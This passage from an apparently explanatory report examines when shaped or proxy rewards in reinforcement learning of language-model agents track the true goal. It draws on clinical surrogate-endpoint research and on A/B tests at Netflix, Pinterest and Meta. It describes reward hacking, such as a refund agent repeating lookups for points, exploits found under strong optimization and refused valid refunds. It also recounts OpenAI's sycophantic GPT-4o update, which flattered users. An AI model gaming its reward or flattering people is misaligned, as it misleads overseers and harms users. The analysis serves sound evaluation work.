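Under GRPO, partial credit can let the easier instruction dominate training. Suppose that in a group of 64 attempts, 23 follow neither instruction, 40 follow only the easier one, and one follows both. With partial credit, the advantage is about 2.7 for the full success and about 0.7 for each partial success, so the 40 partial successes have a combined advantage about ten times that of the full success. With an all-or-nothing reward, only the full success would have a positive advantage. If the model later always follows the easier instruction and never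 the harder one, every attempt scores half a point, all the advantages are zero, and learning stops.

However, in the experiment where the model learned only the easier instruction with partial credit, the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction. With some other pairs, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit even though one had started out much easier, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. A large gap between the starting probabilities therefore suggests that partial credit may fail, but does not reliably predict it.

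Designers can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on tasks where the starting policy almost never succeeds. Training worked better when it started with partial credit and then switched to an all-or-nothing reward than when it used the all-or-nothing reward throughout. This fits the theory, since partial credit helps most before the first successes and is most likely to hold the policy back afterward.

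### A reward together with a policy and an algorithm

It can be misleading to call a reward "valid" without saying which policy it will train. Of the 13 reward models, Internlm2-1_8b-reward had the sixth-highest ranking accuracy, at 82.8%, but its effect on the true reward depended heavily on the starting policy.

| Starting policy | Change in true reward with this reward model | Range with the other 12 |
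|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 2.01 to 2.26 |

This reward model was the best choice for the OLMo model but made two other models much worse. A GPT model preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B policy to its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons, so the damage wasn't just an artifact of the stand-in for the true goal. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was a middling 85%, which did not predict the failure either.

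The training algorithm matters too. In Wang's household tasks, the same added reward was ruinous when GRPO divided by the standard deviation and harmless when it didn't. But Shang and colleagues, who ran their main comparison with a method called RLOO, saw similar patterns with GRPO. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* adds that training data and how developers sample answers can also affect the outcome, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to the reward alone.

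Predictive validity therefore depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm as well as the reward. If the retailer tests its points on one language model and then switches to a newer one, the earlier result is only weak evidence of how the points will work with the new model. The new agent may already look up every order, so points for lookups would teach it nothing, or it may find an exploit that the old agent never tried.

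The correlations for reward models don't apply directly to hand-written rewards, because they come from learned rewards that score complete answers, usually to a single prompt. The reasons that accuracy can fail to predict results after training still apply, since they depend only on how often the policy does something, how much reward it gets for it and how the algorithm turns that into an update.

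The effect of partial credit within a long attempt is less clear. Two complete answers compete for probability, but looking up an order can be a step toward issuing the right refund. Rewarding the lookup might therefore help the agent succeed, much as a mediocre answer can help when it resembles the best one. Shang and colleagues did not extend their theory to multi-turn conversations or to rewards for individual steps. The retailer can get some evidence by comparing how often its agent issues the right refund after a lookup with how often it stops after the lookup. It can then check whether training increases the number of right refunds as well as the number of attempts that stop at the lookup.

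## When a gain in the proxy stands for a gain in the goal

Recorded attempts can show that attempts with more points succeed more often, but this is a correlation. Training on the points depends on a different claim, that an intervention which raises the points will also raise the success rate.

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome they care about, such as death, takes years to observe. They often measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size, and call it a surrogate endpoint. They may know that patients with lower blood pressure live longer, but before they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure, they also need to know that patients live longer when the drug lowers it.

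### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, which are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppress these extra beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, the trial enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats per hour. Doctors randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a study drug suppressed that patient's extra beats, so the drugs' effect on the surrogate was not in doubt.

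The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. Other cardiac causes killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

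Nonfatal problems such as fainting and new heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so other early measures would not have revealed the harm either. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed patients. Nobody could have predicted the result from any amount of data on untreated patients, because the drugs caused the harm.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), Chen and colleagues named this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

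Suppose the retailer trains its refund agent on the points and compares 1,000 attempts from before training with 1,000 from after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring attempts | 400 | 700 |
| Successes among them | 320 (80%) | 350 (50%) |
| Low-scoring attempts | 600 | 300 |
| Successes among them | 120 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| All successes | 440 (44%) | 380 (38%) |

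Training raised the share of high-scoring attempts from 40% to 70%, yet the success rate fell by six percentage points. The correlation between a high score and success was 0.59 before training and still 0.38 afterward. Remeasuring the correlation would have exposed the repeated lookups in the earlier example, but here the drop is only a weak sign of a problem.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, and treated patients must do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The refund example meets the first two but fails the third, because high-scoring attempts succeed 80% of the time before training and 50% after. The retailer can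 check the first two using the base policy's outcomes and the trained policy's points, but the third requires outcomes for the trained policy.

### How a treatment can help the surrogate and harm the outcome

VanderWeele showed that the surrogate paradox occurs only when at least one of three causal routes is present. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* rephrases these routes as questions for researchers to ask about a proposed surrogate.

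Training on a proxy might also harm the goal in a way that doesn't involve the proxy. Training changes the whole model, so an agent rewarded for citing the refund policy may also start refusing more borderline requests. Customers would then lose refunds they are owed, even if the citations do no harm.

The proxy and the outcome may also be correlated only because something else, such as how simple a request is, causes both. Raising the proxy then does not improve the outcome (causal Goodhart), so even a small side effect of training can lower the success rate.

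Training can raise the proxy in cases where the proxy doesn't affect the goal. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 requests are simple and succeed 80% of the time with or without an order lookup. The other 100 are complicated, and a lookup raises their success rate from 20% to 80%. Training raises the lookup rate on simple requests from 50% to 90% and lowers it on complicated ones from 90% to 50%. Overall, the lookup rate rises from 54% to 86%, but successes on complicated requests fall from 74 to 50, while successes on simple ones stay at 720.

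In this example, lookups never hurt anyone, and on average they cause more success. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out more generally that a positive causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome is not enough to exclude the surrogate paradox. So an experiment proving that lookups help does not show that training on lookups will help.

### Prentice's criteria

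The best-known attempt to define a trustworthy surrogate predates the name of the paradox. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the criteria for checking this as four conditions. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, they are:

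- Z affects S.
- Z affects T.
- S predicts T.
- Among patients with the same S, Z makes no difference to T, or P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition, which matters most, is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The refund example fails this condition because predicting whether a high-scoring attempt succeeds also requires knowing which policy produced it.

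The criteria have several weaknesses. Researchers want a surrogate because they can't easily measure the treatment's effect on the true outcome, but they must demonstrate that effect to meet the second criterion. To meet the fourth, they must prove that a difference is zero, and a small study can fail to find a difference that exists.

Freedman and colleagues tried to avoid the second problem in 1992 by estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. This estimate is often useless. In two ovarian cancer trials the estimate was 134%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 195%, and in an eye disease trial the interval ran from −19% to 141%. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that a quantity that can fall below zero or exceed 100% isn't really a proportion, and that a precise estimate needs an overwhelming treatment effect on the true outcome, which is rare.

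Even with perfect data, a surrogate with more than two levels can change without changing how often the outcome occurs. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed 1,000 imaginary patients in three surrogate categories, where the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients regardless of treatment. The treatment moves many patients from the middle category to the two ends, but these shifts cancel out, and the outcome occurs in 56% of patients in both groups. A reward's distribution can change in the same way if training makes both very low and very high scores more common.

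Another problem arises when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value is not the same as experimentally holding the surrogate fixed. For example, a better refund agent may start earning high scores on hard requests too. Its high-scoring attempts would then include more hard cases and succeed less often than before, even though training had made no customer worse off.

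Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general and cited a large prevention trial that improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

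### Association across patients and across trials

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the pass-or-fail criteria with measures of how well the surrogate works. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) extended the idea to data from several trials, which lets researchers measure two kinds of association separately.

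Individual-level association is the squared correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome among patients, after removing differences due to the trial and the treatment. For trial-level association, let αᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ its effect on the true outcome. In the simplest version, the measure is

R²_trial = [correlation of αᵢ and βᵢ across trials]².

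A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate exactly determines the effect on the outcome. The individual-level measure shows how well one patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome. Either can be high while the other is low. Measurement noise can make predictions for single patients unreliable but still average out over a large trial. A surrogate that predicts each patient's outcome well may still fail to predict a drug's effect on that outcome.

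| Disease | Surrogate | True outcome | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the disease progresses | Survival time | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Macular degeneration | Change in vision at 6 months | Change in vision at 12 months | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Buyse and colleagues concluded that time to progression is a usable surrogate for survival in ovarian cancer, but that vision at 6 months is a poor surrogate for vision at 12 months. The ovarian cancer trials would have failed a strict application of Prentice's criteria because the effect on survival was not statistically significant in the two larger trials. The practical gain from using this surrogate was still modest, because most patients died within a year of progression.

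The figure of 0.95 calls for some caution. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian trials, so they treated each medical center in the two larger ones as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units. All 50 compared the same two drug combinations, so the result doesn't show that the surrogate would work for a different drug. Some units had as few as two patients, and in units that small, chance can create an association. If the patients who received one combination at a small center happen to be healthier, that combination will appear to improve both progression and survival. The 0.95 comes from a model that separates this noise from real differences, but its standard error is about 0.10.

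A single trial can't provide trial-level evidence, because it yields only one pair of effects, one on the proxy and one on the goal. Researchers can predict from it only by assuming that the ratio between the two effects will be the same in the next trial.

### How large a gain in the surrogate must be

A doctor can't tell from a high R² whether a particular improvement in the surrogate is large enough to trust. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) therefore proposed a measure in the surrogate's own units, the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that would predict a nonzero effect on the true outcome.

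Suppose that in past trials each extra month without progression was associated with 0.7 extra months of survival, with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 2.1 months. A drug that delays progression by two months then has a predicted survival benefit of 1.4 months, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.5. The lower end reaches zero at a delay of three months, which is the threshold. In real data the interval widens for effects unlike those in past trials, which raises the threshold.

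Noise in the new trial adds to the uncertainty. In one of the smaller ovarian trials, with 274 patients, the three-drug combination lengthened typical time to progression by about 28%. From this, Buyse and colleagues predicted 19% longer survival, close to the observed 15%, but the interval ran from about 8% shorter survival to 53% longer. None of the predictions they reported for individual centers and trials differed significantly from zero, despite the R² of 0.95.

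### The surrogate index

Many organizations have no collection of past trials, but they do have records that contain both early measurements and later outcomes. In 2019, Athey and colleagues proposed using such records to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome, called a surrogate index. In symbols, the index is

h(S, X) = E[T | S, X],

where S now stands for all the early measurements and X for characteristics that people had before the treatment. Researchers estimate h from the historical records, calculate it for everyone in a new short experiment, and take the difference in its average between the treated and untreated groups as the estimated long-term effect.

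The method requires early measurements to relate to later outcomes in the same way in the records as in the experiment. It also requires the surrogacy assumption, which extends Prentice's fourth condition to a set of surrogates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this assumption as requiring that the treatment affect later outcomes only through the surrogates.

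In the refund example, the base policy's records give an index of 0.8 for high-scoring attempts and 0.2 for low-scoring ones. After training, 70% of attempts score high, so the index predicts a success rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. This is 18 percentage points above the base policy's 44%, but the actual success rate falls by six points.

The retailer could not have found the error in its short-term data, which included the trained policy's points but not its outcomes 30 days later. The only records with outcomes came from the base policy. The retailer would have seen the same numbers if the trained policy's high-scoring attempts had still succeeded 80% of the time. Adding more early measurements, such as the number of lookups or the customer's last message, makes the assumption more plausible because the treatment then has fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting any of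 the measurements. Testing the assumption still requires waiting for true outcomes under at least some treatments.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the usual method estimates the later effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment does, so it is biased if the treatment continues to have direct effects. Product updates, for example, usually stay in place. Reward training has a similar problem. Measurements from a pilot run can help predict the later results of the policy it produced, but they are much less useful for predicting what another 2,000 training steps would do to that policy.

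### Trained policies as trials

The medical terms carry over to shaped rewards once the units are clear.

| Clinical research | Training on a shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Patient | Attempt |
| Untreated group | Attempts by the base policy |
| Treatment | A change in training, such as a new reward or a longer run |
| Surrogate | Points |
| True outcome | True-goal measure |
| One trial | One trained policy, compared with the base policy |

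The AUROC and correlations from recorded attempts are individual-level evidence. For trial-level evidence, the retailer would train several policies, measure each one's gain in average points and in the true-goal measure, and check whether the two gains correlate across policies. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. With the curt agent and the one that repeats its lookups, the points perfectly predicted the true goal within each agent's records but scored the worse agent higher.

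The number of policies limits the precision of this evidence, no matter how many attempts each policy makes. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.98 with six policies, and 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. Several saved versions from one training run provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs because each version inherits the behavior of the one before it.

The noise that affected the small medical centers can also affect this comparison. If the retailer measures points and outcomes on the same 100 attempts per policy, a policy that happened to get easy requests will look better on both. Even if the policies were identical, their averages would tend to correlate about as strongly as points and success do across single attempts. Measuring points on one set of attempts and outcomes on another removes this source of correlation.

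### Drugs do not search for a higher score

Encainide's developers could select it for suppressing extra heartbeats, but its chemistry fixed its effects, and the drug did not adjust itself in each patient to suppress more beats. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy at every update to raise the proxy reward, and it keeps whatever raises that reward, including side effects and exploits that no designer would have chosen.

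This makes it risky to assume that the next policy will resemble earlier ones. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) assume that the effects of past and new product experiments come from the same distribution, an assumption they call strong. It is fairly reasonable when engineers propose similar product changes year after year, but much less so when the new treatment is a longer or more aggressive search for points.

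Trial-level evidence can extrapolate very badly. In the earlier example of a rare exploit, the strongest optimisation pressure made nearly every attempt fail, but a retailer with only the runs under mild pressure would see points and success rise together and would expect harder training to increase both.

Prentice's fourth condition is also harder to meet, because it requires a given score to predict the same result on the true goal under every treatment. Training on the points tends to change how the agent earns them. The agent may earn a high score through correct refunds before training and through extra lookups afterward.

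Unlike medical researchers, designers can train a policy hard on the points, evaluate it on simulated or closely supervised requests, and discard it if it fails. The retailer can therefore include deliberately overtrained policies in its trials, so that the largest gain in points it studies is at least as large as the gain it expects from the final run.

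## Business-level evaluation of a shaped reward

The retailer can overtrain refund agents in simulation at little risk, but simulated customers don't get in touch again 30 days later. To learn whether the points predict repeat contacts and costs, the retailer has to let several trained policies handle real cases, with customers randomly assigned to each policy. Companies call this an A/B test, and they call each group of customers assigned to the same policy an arm.

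### Running the test

For the refund agent, the test has six steps:

1. Train several policies that differ in their shaping, for example in the weight on the points or the length of training. Train one more for the same number of steps on the success check alone.
2. Try all of them on simulated requests and remove any that would harm customers.
3. Assign each customer to one policy at random, and keep the customer with that policy throughout the test.
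4. Score every conversation with the same points formula, including those of the unshaped policy.
5. Wait 30 days, then record repeat contacts and net cost.
6. Subtract the unshaped policy's averages from those of each shaped policy. This gives one change in points and one change in outcome per policy, which the retailer can then compare.

Without random assignment, a newer agent might get simpler requests or a quieter month, which would improve both its points and its outcomes. The retailer should assign customers rather than conversations, because otherwise an agent would get customers whom another agent had annoyed. The formula in step 4 must be the same for every policy, since doubling a weight raises the score even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

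The unshaped policy shows whether the points were worth adding at all. Suppose the test gives these results:

| Policy | Average points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success check only | 1.8 | 46% |
| Light shaping | 2.4 | 41% |
| Medium shaping | 2.9 | 43% |
| Heavy shaping | 3.3 | 44% |

All three shaped policies do worse than the policy trained without points. The correlation between points and success is 0.99 among the shaped policies, but −0.32 when the policy trained without points is included. If the retailer compared only the shaped policies, it might conclude that heavier shaping is better.

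A limitation of step 2 is that the live test leaves out the most heavily optimized policies, because the retailer can't give real customers an agent that it expects to refuse valid refunds. The test's results may therefore not hold under stronger optimization pressure.

### Noise in the outcome

Each policy's measured success rate is its true rate plus sampling noise. If the noise is unrelated to the points, it weakens the correlation across policies:

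measured correlation = true correlation × √(true variance / total variance).

Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around 50%. With 625 cases per policy, each measured rate also has a standard error of 2 points, so half the variance in the measured rates is noise. A true correlation of 0.8 then appears as about 0.57. With 10,000 cases per policy, it would appear as about 0.78.

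However, more cases don't make up for having few policies. With eight policies, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.96.

### Noise that the points and the outcome share

Noise can also make a proxy look better than it is, for example when one policy happens to get easier customers. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with 1,500 artificial experiments, each with one measured effect on a proxy and one on a long-term outcome.

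| | Variance of each effect | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| Measured effects | 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.53 |

In one example, a weak proxy appears to have a correlation of 0.53 with the long-term outcome, when its true correlation is 0.20. The example is exaggerated, but in a collection of 307 real A/B tests, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

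Their correction works because the last row is the sum of the first two. A company can estimate the noise row from the variation among users within each experiment. Subtracting it from the last row leaves a covariance of 0.002 and variances of 0.01, which gives the true correlation of 0.20. In practice they fit a hierarchical model, assuming that true effects are normally distributed across experiments and finding the distribution that best explains the measurements. This gives noisier experiments less influence than simple subtraction would.

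The retailer could also remove the shared noise by measuring points on one random half of each policy's customers and outcomes on the other half, but each half is noisier than the whole. In the example, the correlation between the halves would be only 0.04, because the covariance is still 0.002 but each variance rises to 0.05. To recover the correlation of 0.20, the retailer would also have to estimate the true variances by measuring both points and outcomes in each half and calculating the covariance of each measure between the halves.

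Both corrections work much better with hundreds of experiments than with eight policies, where the estimated true variance can even be negative. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a placebo test that the retailer can still run. The retailer shuffles the policy labels among customers at random, so that no group has a real advantage, then recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled correlations are often as high as the real one, the real one is weak evidence.

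### What companies have found

Netflix has tested whether an early metric leads to the same launch decisions as a longer measurement. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 arms from 200 tests of personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each arm's average outcome over 63 days, and assumed that Netflix would launch any arm with a statistically significant positive effect.

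The 14-day predictions led to the same launch decision as the full 63-day measurement about 95% of the time. Precision was 79%, meaning that 79% of the arms that would have been launched based on the predictions also passed at 63 days. Recall was 65%, so the predictions missed about a third of the arms that passed. These figures imply that only about 10% of the arms passed at 63 days, so a company that never launched anything would have made the right decision about 90% of the time. Precision and recall are therefore more informative than the 95% agreement rate.

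The paper also describes the 95% as agreement between statistical conclusions, but that can't be right. About 86.5% of the predictions and 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so the predictions and results must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases. The most reassuring result is that decisions based on the predictions would not have launched any arm with a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

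Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worth the missed launches. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to achieve the same gains, but the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. Their argument is reasonable for a company with plenty of ideas to test, but we can infer little from it about refund points. The Netflix predictions used an early part of the outcome itself, measured on the same users, so some agreement was inevitable. The same isn't true of points for looking up an order, which is not an early part of repeat contacts.

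Sigerson and colleagues provide broader but less systematic evidence from a workshop with 26 experts at 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from game players. For example, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active.

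These exceptions matter for shaped rewards because an agent can often raise its score by lowering quality in ways that the score doesn't measure. One participant described a similar problem with human designers. Engagement after seven days may have predicted engagement after 60 days in past tests, but it stops being a reliable predictor when a team tries to raise the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days.

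The claim that reversals are rare also depends on which tests companies keep running. They usually end tests early when the results are obviously bad, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

### Combining a proxy with the main metric

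Companies often have some data on the outcome they care about, but not enough to detect small effects. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding on a weighted average:

blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the main metric.

The best weight a depends on the size of the test. Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per arm, clicks had a weight of 52% in the best blend. Below about 2 million users per arm, the best blend used only clicks, and at 25 million, plays had about 90% of the weight. Chou also split each test into halves and found that shared noise had little effect on the relationship between clicks and plays.

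Decisions based only on the proxy can get worse as tests get larger. In Chou's simulations, some changes had no true effect on the main metric, and relying only on the proxy led to launching more of them as tests grew. A larger test is better at detecting a small change in clicks, even when that change does not increase plays. If the retailer runs a large live test, it should therefore give most of the weight to repeat contacts.

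Blending assumes that new experiments resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a policy trained to raise the proxy. The retailer would be safer blending repeat contacts with an early measure outside the reward, such as whether a reviewer thinks the customer got the right answer.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares launch rules more directly, by how much each would have improved Netflix's main metric across 123 past tests. Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result. The method tests the decisions a proxy leads to, but it requires far more past experiments than most teams training agents have.

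### Proxies that fail for some users

An average can hide groups for whom the proxy gives the wrong signal. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores proxies by combining the correlation between effects on the proxy and the outcome, how often the two effects have the same sign, and a fragility rate. Fragility is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term outcome. The best proxy for each dataset had a fragility rate of 13% in advertising and 68% in video recommendation, although decisions based on these proxies agreed with the long-term outcome at least 96% of the time.

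This agreement is much weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks. Amudala built the 80 experiments from two public datasets. Based on the long-term outcome, launching was the right decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments, so a rule that launched everything would have done equally well. The 50 advertising experiments were also random slices of a single trial, so they all had the same true effect. The correlation of 0.42 between effects on the proxy and the outcome can therefore only come from shared noise.

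Checking segments is still useful. The retailer could compare points with repeat contacts separately for simple and complicated requests, since an agent might improve on simple requests and get worse on complicated ones. Both measures should come from the same segment. Amudala instead compares the proxy in each segment with the outcome for everyone, which counts a proxy as wrong if it correctly shows that one group is worse off.

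### Rewards redesigned for later behavior

Recommendation systems have a version of the refund agent's problem, because clicks arrive immediately but satisfaction is hard to observe. According to *GenRec* (2026), a paper on a Netflix ranking model, a model trained on short-term engagement might recommend binge-watching at the expense of discovery. Netflix therefore uses separate reward models to give more weight in training to the kinds of engagement that have correlated with good long-term outcomes. Those outcomes are noisy and slow to appear, so the reward models learn more stable proxies for them from historical data. Some of the correlation they learn may only reflect that keen users do more of everything.

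Pinterest tested a similar redesign on users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards based on what happens after a recommendation, including longer sessions, signs of dissatisfaction and interest in new subjects. The developers chose these rewards by analyzing past interactions, then ran A/B tests, which showed consistent improvements in engagement and retention. They have since deployed the system on several parts of the site. The A/B tests are better evidence than the analysis of past interactions because they measured the effect of using the new rewards. The tests do not show that optimizing the rewards harder would raise retention further.

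### An advertising model trained on clicks

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) ran a business-level test of AdLlama, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite advertisers' text. They first trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, treating the ad with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. They then used PPO to train AdLlama to write text that scored well, with penalties for length and for moving away from the starting model.

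The reward model picked the better ad in only about 57% of new pairs, barely above chance. Noise in the clicks may be part of the reason. An ad needed at least 2,000 views to enter the data. For two ads with 2,000 views each and a click-through rate of 3%, the difference in measured rates has a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points, or 18% of the rate, so even a perfect judge of ad text would often appear wrong.

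For ten weeks in 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the model it was built from by reinforcement learning. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval for the relative increase is about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Better writing may not explain all of it, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which gave Facebook's delivery system more versions to choose from.

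The experiment shows that a weak reward model can produce a better policy, but it compared only two policies, so it can't show how closely gains in the reward track gains in clicks. The developers had evidence that the reward eventually stops tracking clicks, because with more training it kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to help choose which version to release.

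Clicks are also a proxy. Jiang and colleagues note that the usual goal is conversions, such as purchases, but these are so rare that the data are much noisier. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads and variations. They describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but this follows only if the extra clicks led to purchases about as often as the earlier ones. Ad text that attracts curious people who don't buy anything would raise the click-through rate and could lower the return.

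### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the A/B test seems to have worked but measured the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

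One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This reward applied to whole answers rather than steps, but like the refund points, it was an easy-to-collect signal added to a main reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update looked good in most offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favorable numbers, and it chose to launch.

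The metrics in the company's A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns, so it was judging the model partly by a signal it had trained the model to improve. Randomization can show that an update causes people to give more positive feedback, but not that the answers are good for them.

A longer test might not have solved this. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Measuring retention over several months would reveal the problem if users tired of the flattery. But if flattery brought them back more often, retention would rise, and the company would have stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as a user the model encourages to make a reckless decision.

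It's unclear from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the retailer should test the complete reward it plans to use, not only each term separately. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

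### Whose goal a business metric expresses

A business metric usually reflects the goal of the organization that chose it. In the advertising test, Meta earns money from ads, advertisers want sales, and the people who see the ads may want neither. The click-through rate can rise because the ads become more relevant, which can serve all three, or because the text is misleading.

The same ambiguity appears in *GenRec*, where the reward has to account for both members' long-term satisfaction and business requirements, such as a balance between films, games and podcasts. Recommending more games may help members discover something they enjoy, but it may also serve Netflix's interest in promoting games to people who would rather watch a film.

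Users can also disagree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Averaging their preferences favors what most users like, even if a minority needs something different.

The refund retailer has the clearest conflict. An agent that makes refunds tedious to get can reduce both cost and repeat contacts, because some customers give up. A randomized test would correctly find that this agent improves both measures. To detect the harm, the retailer needs a measure that doesn't improve when customers give up. It could have independent reviewers check a random sample of closed cases from each policy and calculate how much money customers were owed but did not receive.

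## Deciding when to rely on a shaped reward

Once the retailer has a trusted measure of its goal, it must still decide whether its evidence justifies training on the points, and for how long. Published research supports parts of the six steps below, but nobody has tested them as a sequence, so their order is an inference.

| Step | What published work supports | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the true-goal measure and pass marks before seeing results | Two studies did this, and one later exposed a false result of its own | Where to set the pass marks |
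| 2. Collect attempts from several policies, including one trained hard on the proxy | Samples from a single policy missed a planted exploit | How many policies are enough |
| 3. Search for high-scoring failures | Trained adversaries found exploits in reward models | That they work as well on hand-written points |
| 4. Make pilot runs with and without shaping | Many runs show the proxy rising while the true score falls | How well a pilot predicts a longer run |
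| 5. Cap or fade the bonuses, and choose checkpoints on the true-goal measure | Stopping early prevented losses in small artificial tasks | The size of the cap and the speed of the fade |
| 6. Repeat the test after changes | One reward model improved some policies and ruined others | Which changes are too small to matter |

### Fixing the measure and the pass marks

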